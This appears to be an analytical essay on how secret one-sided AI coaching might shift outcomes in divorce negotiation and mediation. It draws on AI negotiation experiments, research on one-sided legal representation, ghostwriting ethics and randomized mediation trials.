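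Maria can tell her chatbot that Tom hates conflict and feels ashamed of the debt. An AI system may understand what such facts imply but fail to use them to its user's advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. They gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

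When only the seller's agent had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one. The agents correctly identified the other side's priorities in their written reasoning, but then tended to give way on those points without getting enough in return. Final prices followed the first price mentioned much more closely than what each side valued. Requiring the agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer did not make the final deals more efficient.

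Those agents were acting alone, though. A coach only has to describe Tom accurately, and Maria can work out for herself how to put pressure on him. She might say she's willing to let a judge go through his debts. Newer models may also be better at using such information, so the result gives Tom little protection.

Tom's own ability to refuse may matter more. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 negotiations in which one AI agent tried to raise money from another that had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave away, compared with 2% for the identity of the agent asking. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Agents that refused the first request usually lost the least.

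If people behave similarly, Tom's loss depends less on how well Maria's chatbot words a request than on whether he feels able to refuse. But the comparison is loose, because only one agent in this game had anything to give, while in a divorce each spouse wants something from the other.

### When the other side knows

Tom doesn't know about the chatbot. If he found out, Maria might lose some of her advantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in groups of three. In each round the players divided 12 points, and any two of them could make a deal without the third. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, though every player was a person.

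In mixed groups, players the others saw as AI earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap was almost as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, and it showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds. Other people's reactions could therefore cancel some of what a person gains from sending a skilled AI agent to negotiate. Godazgar and colleagues didn't test coaching, where a person still does the talking, so it's uncertain whether Tom would penalise Maria for taking advice.

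Knowing that the other side has used AI can also affect a negotiator. *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, Bahmani's (2026) doctoral thesis at York University, describes two experiments in which some people learned that their opponent had used AI for training or assistance. Women who knew this tended to get worse results, while men's results stayed about the same. The evidence was mixed, and knowing about the AI had no overall effect when women and men were analyzed together. Bahmani had expected women to worry about confirming a stereotype and men to feel their masculinity was threatened, but the data supported neither explanation.

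In the second experiment, participants thought they were negotiating with people, but their opponents were AI systems with standardised behaviour. Any difference in the results therefore came from what participants believed about the opponent's preparation. If the pattern holds in a divorce, Tom could put Maria at a disadvantage by mentioning that he had consulted an AI, even if its advice was useless. Requiring people to disclose that they used AI could have the same side effect.

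### Agentic inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as the differences in power and results that may arise because people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number. The paper mainly covers agents that act on their own, but the idea also fits coaching.

Access depends on whether someone can pay for an assistant, use it easily and speak a language it handles well. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability and the ability to use other tools. A spouse whose assistant can search years of bank records may find an account that a basic chatbot would miss. The number of agents also matters because several can work at once. One could check the records while another drafts a proposal and a third plays Tom in a rehearsal. Extra agents add less if they are all alike, so ten copies of the same assistant wouldn't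 give a spouse ten times the advantage.

Sharp and colleagues think agents could widen existing gaps or narrow them. If good assistants become cheap, people who can't afford professional help may benefit most. But people with fewer alternatives are likely to depend on their agents more heavily, so mistakes and interruptions harm them more. For example, a wrong answer about pensions does less damage to a spouse whose lawyer will catch it.

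Giving everyone the same assistant wouldn't necessarily produce equal results either. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly, which suggests that differences between the users affected what their agents achieved. But in Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices. Tone may matter less than how well someone explains what they want. A spouse who knows where the money is and can describe it clearly will probably get more from the same chatbot.

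### From trading games to custody

No published experiment appears to have given an AI coach to one parent in a custody dispute, real or simulated, and measured the effect on the other. The nearest studies involve mediation, which is meant to help both sides. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compares AI and human mediators in the preparation before a mediation. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports on a dispute between a human seller and an AI buyer. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) based more than 14,000 simulated mediations on 330 real Chinese civil disputes, but AI systems played the parties as well as the mediator.

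In the trading experiments, it's easy to see who lost and how much, because losses were measured in money or in chips and points whose value the researchers set. A parent's time with a child has no set value. If Maria gains every weekend and Tom gets two weekday evenings, a researcher can count the hours but can't tell from them how much each parent values that time. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what Tom might lose on the house or the pension than on the schedule, and even for the house and pension, the percentages may not carry over.

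Maria and Tom also have a history and will have to keep dealing with each other, whereas the players in these games were mostly strangers or colleagues whose dealings ended with the last trade. Tom has read Maria's messages for eleven years and may notice when they start to sound like someone else's. If he learns about the chatbot a year later, he may wonder which of her apologies she wrote herself. He could become less flexible about holidays and sick days, and Maria would then lose some of what she had gained. The games can't measure that loss. But couples who have to keep cooperating also have more reason to look for trades that suit both, so a coach could do more good in a divorce than in a market for used bikes.

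The table leaves out the daughter's interests. The swap makes her parents $22,000 better off by their own valuation, even if she has to miss Saturday football with her team. Help for one parent could also benefit her, for instance by preventing a trial. In Godazgar and colleagues' game, two players could leave the third with nothing, but the third could offer one of them a better deal, which a seven-year-old can't do. A judge is supposed to look after her interests before approving the agreement, but that check can take only minutes.

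## What happened when only one side had a lawyer?

Often only one spouse has a lawyer, and researchers have studied disputes with one-sided legal help for decades. They used real cases about pay, debts and children, which the AI experiments mostly lack. But a lawyer can also speak in court and sign papers, which a chatbot can't, so these studies are a better guide to why people seek help, and what happens when the other side lacks it, than to how much Maria would gain from a chatbot.

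### Police pay in New Jersey

*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) studied pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. If the two sides couldn't agree, each made a final offer, and an arbitrator had to pick one without changing it. Every case had a clear winner, so the researchers could count how often each side won with and without a lawyer.

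In 814 arbitration cases, employers won 41% of the time when neither side had a lawyer and 45% when both did. They won 71% when only they had a lawyer and 19% when only the union did. These figures could mislead if parties with lawyers also made more modest offers, which an arbitrator is more likely to accept. The researchers therefore accounted for the offers in the 620 cases where they knew them. Hiring a lawyer was still associated with an increase of about 25 percentage points in either side's chance of winning.

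The gain was also worth more than the lawyer's fee. Having the only lawyer moved the pay rise that arbitrators thought reasonable by 2.1 percentage points in a union's favour, or 2.5 in an employer's. A permanent rise of one per cent was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, while a lawyer cost a union about $5,000 and an employer up to $15,000. Ashenfelter and colleagues reckoned that the fee would pay off in a unit of only five to ten employees.

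They found a similar pattern in other researchers' figures on dismissed workers, small court claims in Pittsburgh and child custody in California.

| Result measured | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side | Only the other side | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer wins a pay dispute | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Union wins a dismissal case | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Share of the claim a plaintiff recovers | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
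| Mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In every row, a party without a lawyer did worst when the other side had one. When both sides had lawyers, the results were much closer to those when neither did, although mothers still got custody less often.

### Why both sides pay for lawyers

Ashenfelter and colleagues compare this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two prisoners separately. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

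Suppose Maria and Tom would each get $200,000 of their $400,000 without lawyers. If only one of them hires a lawyer, $30,000 shifts from the other person to the one with the lawyer, who pays a $15,000 fee. If both hire lawyers, they split the money evenly again, but each pays the $15,000 fee. The table shows the results in thousands of dollars.

| | Tom has no lawyer | Tom has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
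| **Maria has no lawyer** | Maria 200, Tom 200 | Maria 170, Tom 215 |
| **Maria has a lawyer** | Maria 215, Tom 170 | Maria 185, Tom 185 |

If Tom has no lawyer, Maria gets $215,000 by hiring one and $200,000 by going without. If he has one, she gets $185,000 with a lawyer and $170,000 without. She gains $15,000 by hiring in both cases, and so does Tom. So they both hire, and each ends up with $185,000, which is $15,000 less than if neither had, because each pays a lawyer $15,000.

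The same reasoning works for other amounts. If a lawyer on one side shifts *a* dollars to their client and charges *x*, hiring pays whenever *a* is greater than *x*. If both sides hire, each is poorer by *x*. At a fee of $35,000, neither would hire. If Maria can afford the $15,000 but Tom can't, there is no dilemma. She gets $215,000 and he gets $170,000, which is even less than he would get if both had hired lawyers.

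Over time, the New Jersey parties moved towards the expensive result, in which both sides hire lawyers. This happened in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% from 1990 to 1995, and by the end roughly 90% of employers and unions used a lawyer. The same towns and unions could expect to bargain again, which in theory makes it easier to reward restraint, but they hired lawyers anyway. Some other employers and unions do avoid the expense by agreeing to a quick form of arbitration that usually bars lawyers. Maria and Tom will divide their house only once, so neither will have a later chance to reward the other's restraint.

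The fees weren't always wasted. From 1978 to 1983, employers with lawyers offered pay rises more than half a percentage point higher than employers without them, which brought the two sides closer together. Ashenfelter and colleagues take this as a sign that lawyers corrected clients who expected too much from the arbitrator. They found no such effect for employers in later years, or for unions in any year. They also point out that lawyers might increase the total the two sides have to share when there are several issues to trade. Their model leaves this out because a pay dispute has only one issue. A divorce has several, so this benefit could apply there.

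### What remains when help is almost free

If Maria and Tom had access to free chatbots that were as effective as the lawyers, and only Maria used one, she would get $230,000 and Tom would get $170,000. If both used one, each would get $200,000, the same as if neither had. Each would still have a reason to use the chatbot, but they would no longer lose money when both did. Equal access to free help would remove the dilemma if the help were equally good and had no downsides other than money.

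The next table changes one assumption at a time, again in thousands of dollars.

| Use of chatbots | Maria | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses one | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Only Maria uses one | 230 | 170 | 400 |
| Both use equally good ones | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Both do, and each spends $3,000 worth of time | 197 | 197 | 394 |
| Both do, and trials become 10 percentage points more likely | 198 | 198 | 396 |
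| Both do, but Maria's is better | 220 | 180 | 400 |

A hundred evening hours spent with an AI assistant, valued at $30 each, come to $3,000. Both spouses give up their evenings and neither gets a bigger share, which repeats the original dilemma on a smaller scale. A parent who works nights or has the child most of the week also has fewer hours to spend with an assistant, even if it is free.

A lawyer's bill limits how much legal work a client asks for. In an extension of the model, Ashenfelter and colleagues show that a client will keep buying more until spending another dollar brings in only one more dollar. If another letter costs almost nothing, that point comes much later. Maria can send a six-page reply about the sofa, and Tom has to read it and decide whether to answer. If this escalation raised the chance of a trial by 10 percentage points, and a trial cost each of them $20,000, each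 would lose $2,000 on average. A chatbot that calmed people down would make a trial less likely.

Suppose Maria's assistant is better than Tom's and can move $30,000 towards her, while his can move only $10,000 towards him. She gets $220,000 and he gets $180,000. Tom should still use his assistant, since he'd get $170,000 without it, but Maria no longer has any reason to agree that both should stop using them. Tom could also pay $15,000 for a lawyer as effective as her assistant, which would leave him with $185,000. Free help for one spouse can therefore lead the other to pay for a professional.

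A secret chatbot may also be worse for the other party than a lawyer, because the other party doesn't know to respond. Arbitration in New Jersey took months, and each side could see whether the other had hired a lawyer and then hire its own. Ashenfelter and colleagues note that if the response were instant, hiring first would bring no advantage and there could be no dilemma. Tom could open a chatbot within a minute of learning about Maria's, but he doesn't know about it, so her head start could last until they sign. Secrecy would also make an agreement not to use chatbots harder to enforce than an agreement not to hire lawyers, since the couple would have some chance of noticing a lawyer.

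### Custody figures and the selection problem

The custody figures deserve more caution than the pay figures. Robert Mnookin, Eleanor Maccoby and two colleagues published them in 1990, using data from divorces in two Californian counties. Maccoby and Mnookin studied the same counties in their book *Dividing the Child* (1992). They followed about 1,100 families who had filed for divorce in 1984 or 1985, and interviewed parents three times until about three and a half years after they separated (Teitelbaum, *Divorce, Custody, Gender, and the Limits of Law*, 1994). Judges ultimately decided only 1.5% of the cases, so any influence that lawyers had on custody must have come mostly through negotiation.

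Mothers got physical custody in 75% of cases without lawyers, but in only 49% when the father alone had one. That gap may overstate the lawyers' influence, because a father who badly wants his children to live with him has a stronger reason to hire a lawyer over custody than one who would rather they live with their mother. Nearly every mother in the study wanted physical custody, but 29% of fathers interviewed said they preferred the mother to have sole custody.

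Suppose that, of 100 fathers, 70 are happy for the children to live with their mother and hire no lawyer. The other 30 want custody and hire one, and 15 of them get it. Fathers with lawyers then get custody half the time, and fathers without lawyers never do. The gap would be just as large if the lawyers had made no difference. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the people who choose to have a lawyer already differ from those who don't.

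Selection can also make lawyers look useless or harmful. Lawyers' results look better than they should when lawyers turn away weak cases, and worse when people hire them only if they are in serious trouble. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, point to seven studies of American juvenile courts that seemed to show that children with lawyers were more likely to be locked up or taken from home. The studies adjusted for factors such as the seriousness of the offence, but court files don't record everything that makes a case hard.

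An earlier study of unemployment benefit appeals around Boston found that people with representation won 19 to 24 percentage points more often. Greiner and Pattanayak then randomly chose which applicants in the same region and type of appeal would be offered help from a respected student law clinic at Harvard. The offer had no statistically significant effect on who won, and it delayed the decision by about two weeks. Representation may still help people win. Some people without an offer found help elsewhere, the clinic may have attracted unusually capable clients, and the hearings may have been easy to handle alone. But the offer is unlikely to have had a large benefit, despite the gap in the earlier study.

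The New Jersey pay study has the same weakness in principle, since nobody assigned lawyers at random. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this matters less in pay disputes, because they don't depend much on past events and a lawyer with a weak case can persuade the client to make a more reasonable offer. The past matters a great deal in custody disputes. Maccoby and Mnookin found that the best predictor of a legal fight was a father's worry about the child's welfare in the mother's home. A father with that worry might have both a lawyer and a stronger case.

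In *Impact of Legal Representation on Child Custody Decisions*, Kernic (2015) reviews the earlier research and finds only one study that adjusted for other differences between cases. That study, by the Women's Law Center of Maryland, found that a parent was more likely to get custody when only that parent had a lawyer, while joint custody was more common when both did. So some advantage seems to remain after adjustment, though probably a smaller one than the Californian figures suggest.

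Kernic's own study covers couples in King County, Washington, who had children and a documented history of violence by one partner. She matched victims who had lawyers with similar victims who didn't. When victims had a legal aid lawyer, courts were 85% more likely to deny the abusive parent visits with the children and 46% more likely to give the victim sole authority over major decisions. Private lawyers made no clear difference to either result, but their clients were 63% more likely to get an order for supervised visits. Kernic attributes the stronger results to legal aid lawyers' greater experience with violence cases. Matching can't remove differences that the records don't show, but the study supports the idea that the quality of help matters as well as having it. *Connecting Self-Representation to Civil Gideon*, Engler's review of research on many kinds of civil case, likewise concludes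 that people need a skilled advocate who knows the relevant proceedings.

The abusive parents lost time with their children when the victims had better help, but this loss wasn't necessarily unfair either, because the orders were meant to protect the victims and the children.

### What lawyers changed besides who won

Parents in the Californian study more often ended up with joint custody when both had lawyers. According to Kernic's summary, interviews suggested that requests for it reflected lawyers' recommendations more than parents' wishes. In more than half of the cases with joint physical custody on paper, the children didn't really live in both homes and usually lived with their mother. Professional advice can shape what parents ask for, and a chatbot that suggests the same schedule to every user could do this on a larger scale.

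Maccoby and Mnookin also looked for mothers who had given up money to win custody, a trade Mnookin had earlier feared, but found no sign of it. Mothers in the most contested cases received about as much support as other mothers. Maccoby and Mnookin suggest that California's rules on shared property and child support left too little room for such bargaining. If they are right, one-sided coaching will move less money where the law gives a definite answer than where it leaves the couple to argue. But the families they studied had about twice the average income of Californian families with children, so the result may not apply to poorer couples.

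### A randomized study of divorce

Only one study of divorce here avoids the selection problem. *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with a legal charity in Philadelphia that had more requests for help than volunteer lawyers. *Trapped in Marriage*, by the same team, is a longer account. The researchers randomly chose 74 of 311 people who wanted a divorce, and the charity tried to find them lawyers. The other 237 got self-help materials or a referral to cheap services, and could phone with questions. Most participants had no earnings.

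Three years later, 45.9% of the people in the lawyer group had divorced in Philadelphia, compared with 8.9% of the comparison group. When divorces in other Pennsylvania counties are included, the figures were 50.0% and 25.3%. Only 12 of the 237 people in the comparison group started and completed a divorce without a lawyer of their own, and only one of those 12 did so in Philadelphia.

These effects are huge, but they don't measure an advantage over the other spouse. The other spouse had a lawyer in only three of 45 case files from the lawyer group. Most of the divorces involved no order or agreement about money, and other proceedings dealt with custody and support, so the other spouse usually had little to lose. The lawyers mostly helped their clients get through the court's procedures by filling in forms, making sure the other spouse received them, and keeping the case moving.

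The procedures were so demanding that a person could lose weeks by sending a copy where the court required an original. According to the self-help manual, the final decree had to be typed on a form with a red seal, and people could use a public typewriter in a law library that closed at six on most weekdays. The typing rule may never have existed. A good chatbot could explain the order of the forms and catch a missing one, so much of this benefit might be available without a lawyer. But a chatbot relying on the manual would probably repeat the typing rule, whereas a local lawyer could ask the clerk whether it was real.

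Most people in the comparison group made no progress, even though they had written information and someone to call. *Underestimating the Unrepresented*, which describes randomized experiments with judges and with lawyers who work as mediators, argues that information alone can't close the gap, because officials find a party more persuasive simply for having a lawyer. If so, Maria's coaching would help her less in front of a judge than in her messages to Tom.

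### Help that the other side cannot see

Lawyers have long given hidden help too, by ghostwriting court papers for people who then file them as self-represented parties. American lawyers argued for decades about whether this was fair to the opponent.

Judges read papers from people without lawyers generously and may overlook mistakes they wouldn't forgive in a lawyer. A party with a secret lawyer could therefore get both professional drafting and a beginner's leniency, while an opponent who openly hired a lawyer would get only the drafting. New York City's bar association raised this objection in 1987. *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering*, from New York Legal Ethics, recounts that the association's ethics committee said hidden help put the opposing lawyer at a disadvantage and made the court do unnecessary work to protect someone who already had help. The committee proposed labeling such papers "Prepared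 by Counsel".

In 1978 the American Bar Association took a middle position, requiring disclosure that a lawyer had helped but not the lawyer's name. It dropped that requirement in Formal Opinion 07-446, *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007). ("Pro se" means without a lawyer.) The association argued that hidden help does not give a party an unfair advantage. If the lawyer's work is good, the judge will see that from the papers and have no reason to be lenient, because only unclear papers need a generous reading. If the work is poor, the party has gained nothing. A clear paper that leaves out an essential fact should fail no matter who wrote it.

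The opinion also rejects the charge of dishonesty. A lawyer who doesn't sign the papers makes no statement to the court about who wrote them, and people are generally free to get advice without announcing it. The exception is when the client claims to have had no help and that claim can be attributed to the lawyer. Local rules take priority over the opinion, and some require disclosure. Colorado, for example, had just begun to require the lawyer's name and contact details on the papers. The argument continued after 2007, and *Giving Up the Ghost* (Rhodes, 2013) criticised an Alaskan opinion that had allowed ghostwriting so that lawyers could help people too poor to hire them for a whole case.

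The American Bar Association's reasoning about leniency is convincing if judges can recognise professional work, but it is harder to apply to AI. A chatbot can make a hopeless claim sound professional, so polished writing is no longer good evidence that someone with legal training has checked the argument. Unlike a chatbot, a hidden lawyer is also bound by the profession's other rules, such as the ban on helping a client commit fraud, and can be disciplined for breaking them.

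The opinion also doesn't settle what Maria owes Tom while they negotiate, because it concerns whether a judge would treat the helped party too kindly, and no judge reads their messages each evening. Tom's disadvantage is that he doesn't know he should get help too. People can misunderstand the situation even when they can see the other side's lawyer. Brito (2024) examines child support cases in which a government lawyer faces a parent without one, and what leads to confusion about whom the lawyer represents. Unlike Tom, those parents can at least see that a lawyer is involved, which gives them a reason to ask.

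## Can a mediator correct an imbalance of power between the parties?

If Maria and Tom try mediation, the mediator will hear both of them and can notice when either goes quiet. The mediator can also slow the conversation down, ask for documents and refuse to continue. Mediators and law professors have argued since long before chatbots about whether this is enough to protect the weaker spouse.

### Sources of power

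Joan Kelly, a psychologist and mediator, defined power in 1995 as a person's ability "to influence or modify an outcome" (quoted in Narine, *Power Imbalances in Mediation*). Bryan (1992) writes in *Killing Us Softly* that money gives a spouse this ability in two ways. The richer spouse can hire experts, and he can credibly threaten to walk out or prolong the talks because he can live longer without a settlement. Bryan uses "he" because American wives earned on average 26% of their families' income in 1980, and even those who worked full time all year typically earned 38%. Wives earn more today, but money gives the same advantages to whichever spouse has more of it.

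Knowledge often comes with a job or a degree. A corporate finance officer knows what an asset will be worth after tax, and a construction foreman negotiates regularly at work. Verbal skill matters too, because mediation is done by talking. In one custody mediation program that Bryan cites, all the women complained of jumbled and confused thoughts while negotiating with their husbands, except those who were over 45 or had graduate degrees.

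An imbalance of power can also have causes other than money. Bryan lists depression, low self-esteem and low expectations, which can lead a wife to settle for little without any threat from her husband. Fear can have a larger effect. Someone whose partner has hit or monitored her for years may agree to anything that ends the meeting. The parent who has the child most of the week also has power, because that parent can make the other's visits easy or difficult.

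A mediator couldn't add all this up and say whether Maria or Tom is the stronger spouse. Tom may need help when they discuss the debt he is ashamed of, and Maria may need it if the talks drag on while she is waiting for a deposit for a flat.

### Impartiality and informed consent

Suppose Maria has no chatbot, still believes her friend's mistaken figure of 40% and is about to accept Tom's offer of $165,000. If the mediator says nothing, Maria will agree because of a mistake, but correcting her means Tom will have to pay at least $15,000 more to settle.

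A mediator can handle this by telling both spouses that courts in their state usually divide property equally, and that each should see a lawyer before signing. Only Maria gains from hearing this, so impartiality can't mean having no effect on the result. A more workable test is whether the mediator would have spoken up if Tom had been the one who was misinformed.

By the same test, the mediator can't tell Maria to demand $235,000 because Tom will probably settle at $210,000. That would be advice on how to get more of Tom's money, and a mediator who advised both spouses this way would be working against each of them in turn.

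Silke Hansen, who mediated racial and community conflicts for the US Justice Department, thinks mediation won't work without some balance, so a neutral mediator has to help create it by helping the weaker side, as she explains in an interview published by Civil Rights Mediation. The *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation*, which guide American mediators, similarly aim for "equity and full participant engagement". Both justify helping a quiet person take part, but they leave open what a mediator should do if that person takes part fully, understands a bad offer and still accepts it.

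### What mediators do about it

Mediators first try to find out whether a couple should be negotiating at all. The Family Mediation Council's *FMC Code of Practice* (2025), which applies to British family mediators, allows them to meet each potential participant alone before mediation starts. This matters because a frightened spouse is unlikely to describe violence in front of the person responsible for it.

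It is hard to know how well mediators do this. The council's standards board adopted a new guide to screening for abuse in January 2026 and encouraged training in it, but didn't require it. By March the board was worried that a record of who had taken the training wouldn't show whether their practice had improved, according to the *FMSB Meeting Friday 20 March 2026 Approved Minutes*. It discussed spot checks as a cheap way to find out.

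Once talks begin, the mediator can meet each spouse separately. Tom could then say he can't afford the offer, without Maria there to watch his face. The disadvantage is that each spouse learns the other's position through the mediator, so the mediator's choice of words matters more.

The mediator can also insist that both spouses exchange records of their assets, debts and pensions before discussing how to divide them. This helps a spouse who never handled the finances, though the mediator has no power to search for hidden accounts. If a spouse needs advice on whether an offer is good, the mediator can pause the session and suggest that the spouse see a lawyer.

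As a last resort, the mediator can end the session, for example if one spouse is agreeing out of fear or knows too little to give meaningful consent. The mediator should do this without revealing that one spouse is afraid of the other, which would make matters worse for the frightened spouse. Without a mediated agreement, the weaker spouse has to fall back on the alternatives, which for someone who can't afford a lawyer may mean a trial against someone who can.

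### Would the weaker spouse do better with a lawyer?

Trina Grillo, a law professor and mediator, attacked California's compulsory custody mediation in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). Mediators there encouraged parents to look ahead and leave blame behind. But a mother who wants a strict schedule because the father has missed visits for years can't explain her demand without talking about the past. If she gets angry, the mediator may see her as the obstacle. Some mediators could also make recommendations to the judge, so she had a reason to please them, and they could keep her lawyer out of the room.

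Bryan's argument is mainly about the terms of the deal. When lawyers negotiate a divorce, they start from what the law gives each client. In mediation the couple can agree on whatever they like, so Bryan expects the terms to reflect their relative power, and she thinks husbands usually have more. She doubts that mediators will intervene, because around 90% of those in public programs came from mental health professions and about 1% were lawyers, and because the courts that ran most programs wanted quick settlements. Bryan also argues that mediators' views about mothers and fathers made custody agreements more favourable to fathers.

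The evidence on custody doesn't clearly support this. In North Carolina, where lawyers could take part and mediators made no recommendations to the judge, mothers got sole physical custody more often after compulsory mediation than after a trial or negotiation between lawyers. The families weren't randomly assigned, so the difference may reflect the kinds of cases involved. The comparison also doesn't cover money, where Bryan thought mediators were least likely to intervene.

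Kelly replied to the critics in 1995 that power in a marriage depends on the issue, can shift during a session, and doesn't always belong to the husband. A mediator who identifies the problem can often do something about it. If a wife doesn't understand the family business, for instance, the couple can hire an accountant to explain it to both. Kelly's account fits Maria and Tom better than Bryan's, but it is hard to apply, because the mediator has only a few hours to spot the problem between two people who have known each other for eleven years. The mediator may also be part of the problem, if they have the bias towards parties with lawyers that *Underestimating the Unrepresented* describes.

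In *Bring in the Lawyers* (1995), McEwen, Rogers and Maiman argued that both sides of this debate expected too much of mediators. Making mediators responsible for a fair result conflicts with their impartiality, while excluding every unequal couple would deny many people a process they might prefer. They pointed to Maine, where lawyers regularly attended compulsory divorce mediation. The lawyers could advise and protect their clients, so the mediator didn't have to, and the couple could still talk to each other.

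Lawyers don't necessarily turn mediation into a fight. In a study of 32 real negotiations that Lande describes in *Promoting Better Dispute Decision-Making with an AI Tool Built on RPS Theory*, 11 involved lawyers working towards a reasonable deal based on a shared standard, such as the likely ruling, without trying to take advantage of the other side. But lawyers are expensive, and if only Maria can afford one, Tom has no lawyer to protect him in the session.

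### Two randomized trials

The most useful evidence comes from studies that assigned couples at random, because couples who choose mediation may already get along better than those who go to court. *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation* (Emery, 2001) reports a twelve-year follow-up of one such experiment in Charlottesville, Virginia. All the families had asked for a contested custody hearing. The researchers sent 35 families to free mediation at the courthouse and left 36 in the usual process. Mediation averaged about six hours.

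Twelve years later, among parents who lived apart from their children, 30% of those in the mediation group saw them at least once a week, compared with 9% in the other group. The share who had seen their children once or not at all in the past year was 15% in the mediation group and 39% in the other group. Parents who had mediated also changed their agreements more often, an average of 1.4 times compared with 0.3. *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation* found no increase in conflict between the parents associated with these changes, which may show that the parents could adapt as the children grew. The children's and parents' mental health was the same in both groups.

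These are large differences for six hours of mediation. But the follow-up included only about 25 mothers and 25 fathers from each group, so the figures for weekly contact probably represent about eight parents in one group and two in the other. The parents who had mediated were still more satisfied after twelve years, particularly the fathers. A critic like Bryan could say that mediation had given fathers more of what they wanted. But if the mothers also wanted the fathers involved, both gained. The sessions covered only custody, visits and child support, so the trial can't show whether mediation leaves the weaker spouse with less than a fair share of a house or a pension.

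*Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues, 2021) tested mediation where an imbalance of power is most dangerous, among parents in Washington, DC, who reported so much violence that the court's screeners had ruled out ordinary joint mediation. Of 196 cases, the researchers sent 67 back to court, 64 to shuttle mediation and 65 to mediation by video. In shuttle mediation, the mediator walked between separate rooms, and the parents never saw or spoke to each other. In video mediation, the parents could see each other on a screen. The trial excluded cases with an immediate danger, and both parents had to be willing to mediate.

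The first results, which Shack (2021) summarises in *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence, Shuttle and Videoconference*, favoured mediation. Parents who used mediation felt safer and less afraid than those who went to court, and 87% thought the process suited their case, compared with 76% of parents who went to court. Court cases took three times as long to finish. Shuttle mediation led to agreement in 43% of cases and videoconference mediation in 22%.

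Custody terms and parenting time didn't differ significantly between the mediated and court cases. That is mildly reassuring, because a parent who gave way in mediation out of fear should have ended up with worse terms than a judge would have ordered. The mediated cases produced more detailed rules about how the parents would behave. For example, 35% of their final documents limited using the child to carry messages, compared with 10% in court cases.

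After a year, most of the advantages had disappeared. Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues found no significant differences in satisfaction, continuing violence, conflict or how the children were doing. Parents in the video group reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress from the violence than those in the shuttle group, which is a reason to be careful about putting a victim and an abuser on the same screen.

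The trial supports shuttle mediation as an alternative to court for some violent cases, provided that the mediators are well prepared. Applegate, Beck and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing Mediators to Mediate Cases Reporting High IPV*, explain that the trial's mediators had a special manual, in-person training and expert consultation. Ordinary programs may not take such care. *Mediating when domestic violence is a factor*, a survey of American court programs, estimated that at least half of the programs' cases involved violence and that the programs excluded only about 5% of cases over safety or unequal power.

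Neither trial compared mediators who tried to correct an imbalance with mediators who didn't. The trials show that a good process can make people feel safer and keep a parent involved, but not that it can give a weak negotiator a better deal. Kernic's results for victims with legal aid lawyers, though not from a randomized trial, suggest that an expert on the victim's side may change the terms more than a neutral person can.

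### When one party brings an assistant

A mediator may not know that a party has an AI coach. Julia Burns, a British mediator who specialises in disputes over wills and trusts, describes such a case in *Where is AI Heading?*. She joined by video while the parties and their lawyers sat in two separate rooms. In one room, the group would make progress on a point, such as the value of a property, and then return to it as though they had never discussed it. Burns and the client's own lawyer realised only near the end that he had been typing parts of the discussion into an AI system while Burns was in the other room, and reading out prepared responses when she returned.

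The two sides were close to a deal when the man walked out. Burns wonders whether the AI told him to leave as a tactic, but she doesn't know. They settled a few days later at the other side's last offer from that day, so walking out didn't get him a better price. "How can I mediate with someone I can't actually talk to?" she asks. This is one mediator's reconstruction of one difficult case, and people reopened settled points long before they had chatbots. Burns also reports another mediation in which two clients followed every move of a negotiation plan they had brought, and the case settled close to the AI's prediction.

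Separate meetings are meant to protect the quieter spouse, but they can also give one spouse private time with an AI coach and make the coaching harder for the mediator to see. For example, the mediator puts Maria and Tom in separate rooms, brings Maria an offer of $195,000 and leaves her for twenty minutes to think about it. She consults the AI coach on her phone, while Tom waits alone without one. When the mediator comes back, Maria asks for $216,000, gives a clear reason and mentions that Tom would probably prefer weekday evenings. She seems calm and well informed to the mediator.

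A mediator looks for signs of imbalance such as silence, confusion and sudden agreement, which an AI assistant can hide. If Maria reads out a polished answer that she doesn't understand, the mediator may overestimate her understanding. The mediator might also conclude that Tom is just less prepared and give him a little more time when he needs advice. Wang (2026), in *New Toolkit Helps Mediators Manage Power Imbalances Within Eviction Cases*, warns that differences in knowledge and confidence aren't always obvious, even when a landlord's lawyer faces a tenant without one. When one party secretly uses a chatbot, the mediator doesn't have a lawyer's presence as a clue to the imbalance.

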